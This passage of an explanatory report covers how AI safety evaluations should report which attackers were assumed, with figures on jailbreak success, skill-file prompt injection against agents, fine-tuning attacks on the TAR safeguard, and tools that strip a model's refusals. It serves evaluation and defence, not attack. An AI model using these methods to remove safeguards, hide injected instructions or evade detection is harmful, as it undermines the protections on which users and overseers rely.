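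Hosting also makes it easier to impose a minimum cost on attackers. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a forbidden image, so it can be realistic to assume that each attacker there makes only a few queries. A ban costs the attacker at least the price of a new account. The illegal resellers that the NCSC described keep that price low and can mix an attacker's queries with those of many other customers.

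## Reporting which attackers were assumed

Other people need to know which attackers a company chose to defend against. A published attack success rate of 2% could describe forum users who each made one attempt or a research team that made a thousand.

### What belongs beside a success rate

Each of the ten items below has changed the conclusion in at least one published case.

| What to report | A case in which it mattered |
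|---|---|
| Attackers used in training | Training on GCG strings stopped GCG completely but left a model open to persuasion on 65% of requests. |
| Attackers used for tuning | TAR's developers trained against an attack that had beaten an earlier version, then included it in the final test. |
| Attackers held out of both | On four families new to both CHASE models, one training set cut harmfulness by 50.6% and the other by 8.9%. |
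| Access and knowledge | Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defense and 95% with full knowledge of it. |
| Budget | Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 13% of the time with 150 queries and 34% with the largest budget. |
| Number of tries | One random weight edit defeated SEAM on 4% to 5% of requests, while at least one of 96 edits did so on 73% to 96%. |
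| Random seeds | Reshuffling the examples turned a failed attack on TAR into one that recovered most of the knowledge. |
| Measure of success | In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, 3.4% of attempts and 12.7% of sessions succeeded, but attackers eventually obtained every target behavior. |
| Harm to ordinary use | No invited tester found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype classifiers, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic. |
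| Attackers excluded | An image classifier trained against faint changes fell to 0% accuracy when attackers altered only the background. |

A held-out attack becomes a tuning attack once a developer sees it succeed, adjusts the defense and tests again. A careful report would then list it under tuning and include the result from before the adjustment.

Papers should describe an attacker's access in more detail than the label "black-box" provides. In Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy, attackers who can only send queries still differ in how much they control the way the model generates a reply, and in whether they see the probabilities behind it. An attacker who sees the probabilities can tell when a failed attempt came close, and so has more information than one who sees only a refusal.

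A developer can name the kinds of attack it considered and left out, and explain why, even though no list of excluded attackers can be complete. If a company says it left out fine-tuning attacks because customers can't fine-tune the model, readers know to question that exclusion when the company starts selling fine-tuning.

### Averages, worst cases and effort

The same test can produce very different headline figures. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, October 2026), a study of safety evaluations, reanalyzed published attacks on AI agents. The attacker hid instructions in a skill file, which an agent loads to learn how to do a task. The table shows the results for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, against five attack templates.

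| Template | Episodes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0% |
| B | 20 | 0% |
| C | 100 | 0% |
| D | 20 | 0% |
| E | 90 | 87.8% |

Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of the 300 episodes. The average success rate is 17.6% if each template counts equally, and the most successful template succeeded 87.8% of the time. Any of these three figures would accurately summarize the record. The templates ran on different tasks, which may explain part of the spread.

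An average attack success rate is useful to a reader who knows what mix of attackers to expect and can check that the average uses that mix. But it hides how much success varies between attacks, and a developer can lower it by adding weak attacks. For example, adding ten templates that never work would lower the equally weighted average to 5.9% without any change to the model.

Weak attacks can't lower the worst result, which makes it more useful when attackers can try everything. However, "worst result" can mean either the highest success rate of any single attack or the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. Suppose 20 attacks each succeed on 10% of requests, independently of one another, and a developer tests each attack on 40 requests. The highest single rate will average about 20%, because some attacks will exceed 10% by chance. The share of requests on which at least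 one attack succeeds will be about 88%. Both figures tend to rise as a developer adds attacks, so a developer that tests thoroughly can look worse than one that tests very little. Neither figure shows how long the successful attack took.

A plot of attack success against attacker effort can distinguish two defenses that both fail half the time after 1,000 queries, when one fails 40% of the time after ten queries and the other 4%. Computer Weekly reported that the time the AI Security Institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some bypass, so a table showing only whether testers had succeeded would have hidden this progress.

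Effort curves have limitations too. Hours of work are not comparable between experts and novices, and a curve of running costs leaves out preparation, such as the months of work behind the institute's $330 attack on Anthropic's classifiers. Some summaries of effort also leave out failed attacks. For example, the median of 46 queries for attacks on PIGuard covers only the 71% of scenarios in which the search succeeded.

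### What a reported zero means

Without template E, the record for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have contained no successes in 210 episodes, giving a 95% upper bound of about 1.7% on the success rate. That bound would have been correct for the other four templates but far too low for an attacker who used template E.

A result of zero successful attacks can also mean different things when the set of attackers stays the same. The skill-file data included tests of four restrictions on agents: asking the user for confirmation, denying network access, auditing code before running it, and checking the plan a second time. With each restriction, the attacks failed in all 130 episodes. Bhatti and Vaddina then asked how many of those episodes could have shown that the restriction worked.

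| Episodes counted | Which episodes these are | Successes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | All episodes with the restriction | 0 | 2.8% |
| 70 | Those with a comparable unrestricted attack that sometimes worked | 0 | 5.1% |
| 10 | Those whose comparison also ran in the same mode | 0 | 30.8% |

(These bounds come from two-sided intervals, so they are slightly higher than the one-sided bounds that the rule of 3/n approximates.)

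Of the 130 episodes, 30 had no unrestricted counterpart and another 30 involved attacks that never worked anyway, which leaves 70. Only ten of the restricted episodes had several turns. This matters because attacks on unrestricted agents succeeded 70.2% of the time in conversations of several turns and 23.2% in a single turn. Comparing all the restricted episodes with all the unrestricted ones would therefore attribute to the restrictions an effect that may come from shorter conversations.

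Even the bound of 2.8% assumes 130 independent episodes, but many were reruns of the same few setups. The four zeros came from matching episodes, so they amount to one test repeated four times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each attack had succeeded, and in 60 of the 130 episodes it was also the model under attack. If a judge missed 30% of successful attacks, a true success rate of 10% would be measured as 7%.

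The records contain no sign, such as a refused connection, that software blocked any action. The agents may instead have read about the restriction and declined. That would be weaker protection than a working block, because an attacker can influence what an agent notices. In a separate analysis of unrestricted agents, choosing the template to suit GPT-5.4 cut the rate at which the model flagged the attack from 22.6% to 3.0%.

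The main part of *False Floors* shows how a harm rate of zero depends on the test distribution. It studies safety routers, which send each request to whichever of several models seems safest for it. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model. Bhatti and Vaddina collected the answers of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories and divided the categories into five groups. For each group, at least one model had a harm rate of zero, but only someone who had seen the test results could have picked that model. When they picked the safest model using the other four groups, its harm rate on the remaining group averaged 11.3%.

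Most of that difference appeared only when the categories were new. With requests split at random, choosing in advance was about 3 percentage points worse. The size of the difference is uncertain because the 11.3% includes every reply that either of two automated judges rated harmful. With one of those judges alone, the difference was 1.2 points. The effect met the researchers' preset statistical criterion in three of seven collections of safety tests.

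Bhatti and Vaddina recommend that researchers name the groups they hold out, fix the comparison model before seeing the test results, and publish each request's result and group. Readers could then compute an average, a worst case or a bound for the attackers they expect.

### TAR's claim, limited to the attackers tested

The early headline claim for TAR was resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, after "extensive red teaming evaluations" against 28 attackers. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make clear which changes to a model they designed a safeguard for and which they tested. With the updated results and the later tests, a claim of that kind could read as follows:

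> TAR held average accuracy on biosecurity questions to 35.2% against 26 attackers who used supervised fine-tuning, most of them for 500 steps. That figure averages three runs of each attack. Accuracy was 28.1% before any attack and 70.5% without the safeguard. The developers trained against six simulated attackers with runs of 64 steps, and chose some of these attackers after seeing an attack succeed. Attackers who adjusted a small set of added weights (LoRA) largely defeated the safeguard. At 1,000 steps, results varied with the order of the examples, and the most successful of five attacks exceeded 60% accuracy. The safeguard also lowered general knowledge scores by 12.6 points and school mathematics scores from 74.4% to 4.8%. These tests did not cover reinforcement learning, edits to the weights without training, or attackers who write the start of the model's reply.

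The developers' updated results included most of this. The best-of-five figure and the mathematics scores come from Qi and colleagues' tests of the released model, which is one reason to have outsiders test a defense before its developers decide on their main claim.

The longer claim supports different decisions. A company that sells fine-tuning, caps it at 500 steps and doesn't offer LoRA could reasonably consider TAR if it can accept the damage to the model's other abilities. A company about to publish its weights could see that the result doesn't cover its situation. All this is too long for an abstract, but "26 supervised fine-tuning attackers, mostly 500 steps, with LoRA as a known failure" would fit.

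### What official documents ask for

Official guidance now covers parts of this list. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for developers: stating what their safeguards must achieve, describing the safeguards, collecting evidence, planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. For the first step, the institute considers it valuable to include "the threat actors being considered and any assumptions being made". This is close to requesting the assumed attacker distribution, but it is only a recommendation, and a list of threat actors doesn't include their relative weights.

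The institute also recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence. It recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks develop after release. For the same reason, a statement about the assumed attackers needs a date.

NIST's taxonomy provides a shared vocabulary for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, and for the stage at which they attack, but it doesn't classify attackers by number of attempts. Two companies could therefore describe their attackers in identical NIST terms even if one allowed its attackers ten queries and the other allowed a million.

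The European Union has gone further toward formal reporting. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and the European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. Under that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. The measure doesn't specify who applies the pressure or how much they can apply.

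The rules on theft are more specific. A company has to define which threat actors it is protecting the model from, including insiders and non-state outsiders. These security duties end once the company publishes the model's weights. The measure on people who misuse a model they obtained legally has no explicit requirement to name threat actors.

Before release, each company also sends the EU's AI Office a report with all relevant evaluation results, an account of how it ran and scored each test, the access and resources it gave testers, and the limitations of its safeguards. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold, which is a natural place to mention attackers the company left out. Random seeds and the number of attempts aren't on the list of contents, although an account of how a test worked could include both.

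The company must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the company from picking flattering examples, but if 2% of the replies in a test were harmful, five samples would include a harmful one less than 10% of the time.

Some company papers, such as Anthropic's account of its first bounty program and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, already include more information about attackers than these documents explicitly request.

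### From effort to risk

None of these figures shows how much harm will follow. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the example, red-teamers measure how long it takes to get around the safeguards, and the developer feeds the result into an "uplift model", which compares the risk with and without the AI system.

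As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 novices a year would like to cause a certain kind of harm. Without the AI system, it would take each of them 1,000 hours, and 2% would spend that long. With an unprotected system, it would take 100 hours, which 30% would spend. If safeguards add 300 hours, the total is 400, which 8% would spend. Compared with having no AI system, the protected system leads 60 more people a year to put in the necessary time, and the unprotected one leads 280 more to do so.

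The share of people willing to spend a given number of hours is an assumption about attackers, and red-teaming can't measure it. If 16% of novices would spend 400 hours, the increase is 140 people instead of 60. The measured delay may also be too short or too long, since the testers are seldom novices. If somebody publishes a working jailbreak, attackers no longer need the extra 300 hours, and the increase returns to 280 people.

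The last problem is one reason to monitor after release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes that developers keep updating their risk estimate, for example through a continuing bounty program, and improve the safeguards or change the deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. The main advantage of a safety case is that the developer must write down these assumptions, so critics can dispute the 8% directly.

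### Tests with the safeguards removed

For open-weight models, the most important missing attacker has often been someone who removes the safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what three leading developers had disclosed by mid-2025. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from its Llama models but did not disclose its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 included a brief test of harmful requests about subjects such as fraud and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models. To the researchers' knowledge, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

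OpenAI's gpt-oss study, published in August 2025, was an exception. The review covers disclosures up to that summer, so it can't establish what developers have published about models released since. Companies that follow the EU code also commit to giving some independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one. Their reports must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, meaning one from which testers have drawn out all the ability they can. The AI Office may therefore hold results the public hasn't seen.

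Dombrowski and colleagues built a set of tools to make such tests easier. The tools remove a model's refusals, either by fine-tuning it on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing its weights. They then estimate the safety gap as

A₁C₁ − A₀C₀,

where A is the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions about hazardous subjects, C is the share of dangerous requests it complies with, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after removal. In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, whose models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, the gap grew with size. A refusal rate measured with the safeguards in place therefore becomes less informative as models become more capable.

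The measure is rough. A model that guesses at random gets 25% of the questions right, so if its compliance rises from 5% to 95%, guessing alone gives it a gap of 22.5 points. Multiplying the two averages also assumes that a model's knowledge covers the requests it refuses and those it answers equally well. The trend across sizes is more reliable than any single value, because guessing adds about the same amount to the gap of any model whose refusals disappear.

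### Whether detailed reports help attackers

Companies can object, with some reason, that a report of this kind helps attackers find weaknesses. A table that shows translation attacks succeeding 90% of the time gives readers a method to try, and a list of untested attacks may suggest others. The danger is greatest when the developer has not yet fixed the weakness, or can't fix it because people already have copies of the model.

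Most of the ten items reveal no attack method, though. The number of attempts, the random seeds, the measure of success and the effect on ordinary users are of little use to an attacker. A developer can also report results by attack family without publishing a working prompt. Dombrowski and colleagues similarly released their 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks without answers.

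Different readers can also receive different amounts of detail. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers share their full justification with relevant third parties for criticism, and sees value in publishing a redacted version. Under the EU code, a company that wants to keep an independent evaluator's findings secret can normally delay their publication by no more than 30 business days. Longer delays are allowed only when exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

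Secrecy protects a model more when its weakness is harder to find again. If an automated search can find the weakness within about a hundred queries, hiding the results delays an attacker very little. If an attack would take an expert weeks to reproduce, like the institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers, withholding the procedure can give the developer time to fix the weakness. The public report can still include the attack's cost, its success rate and the number of queries it took.
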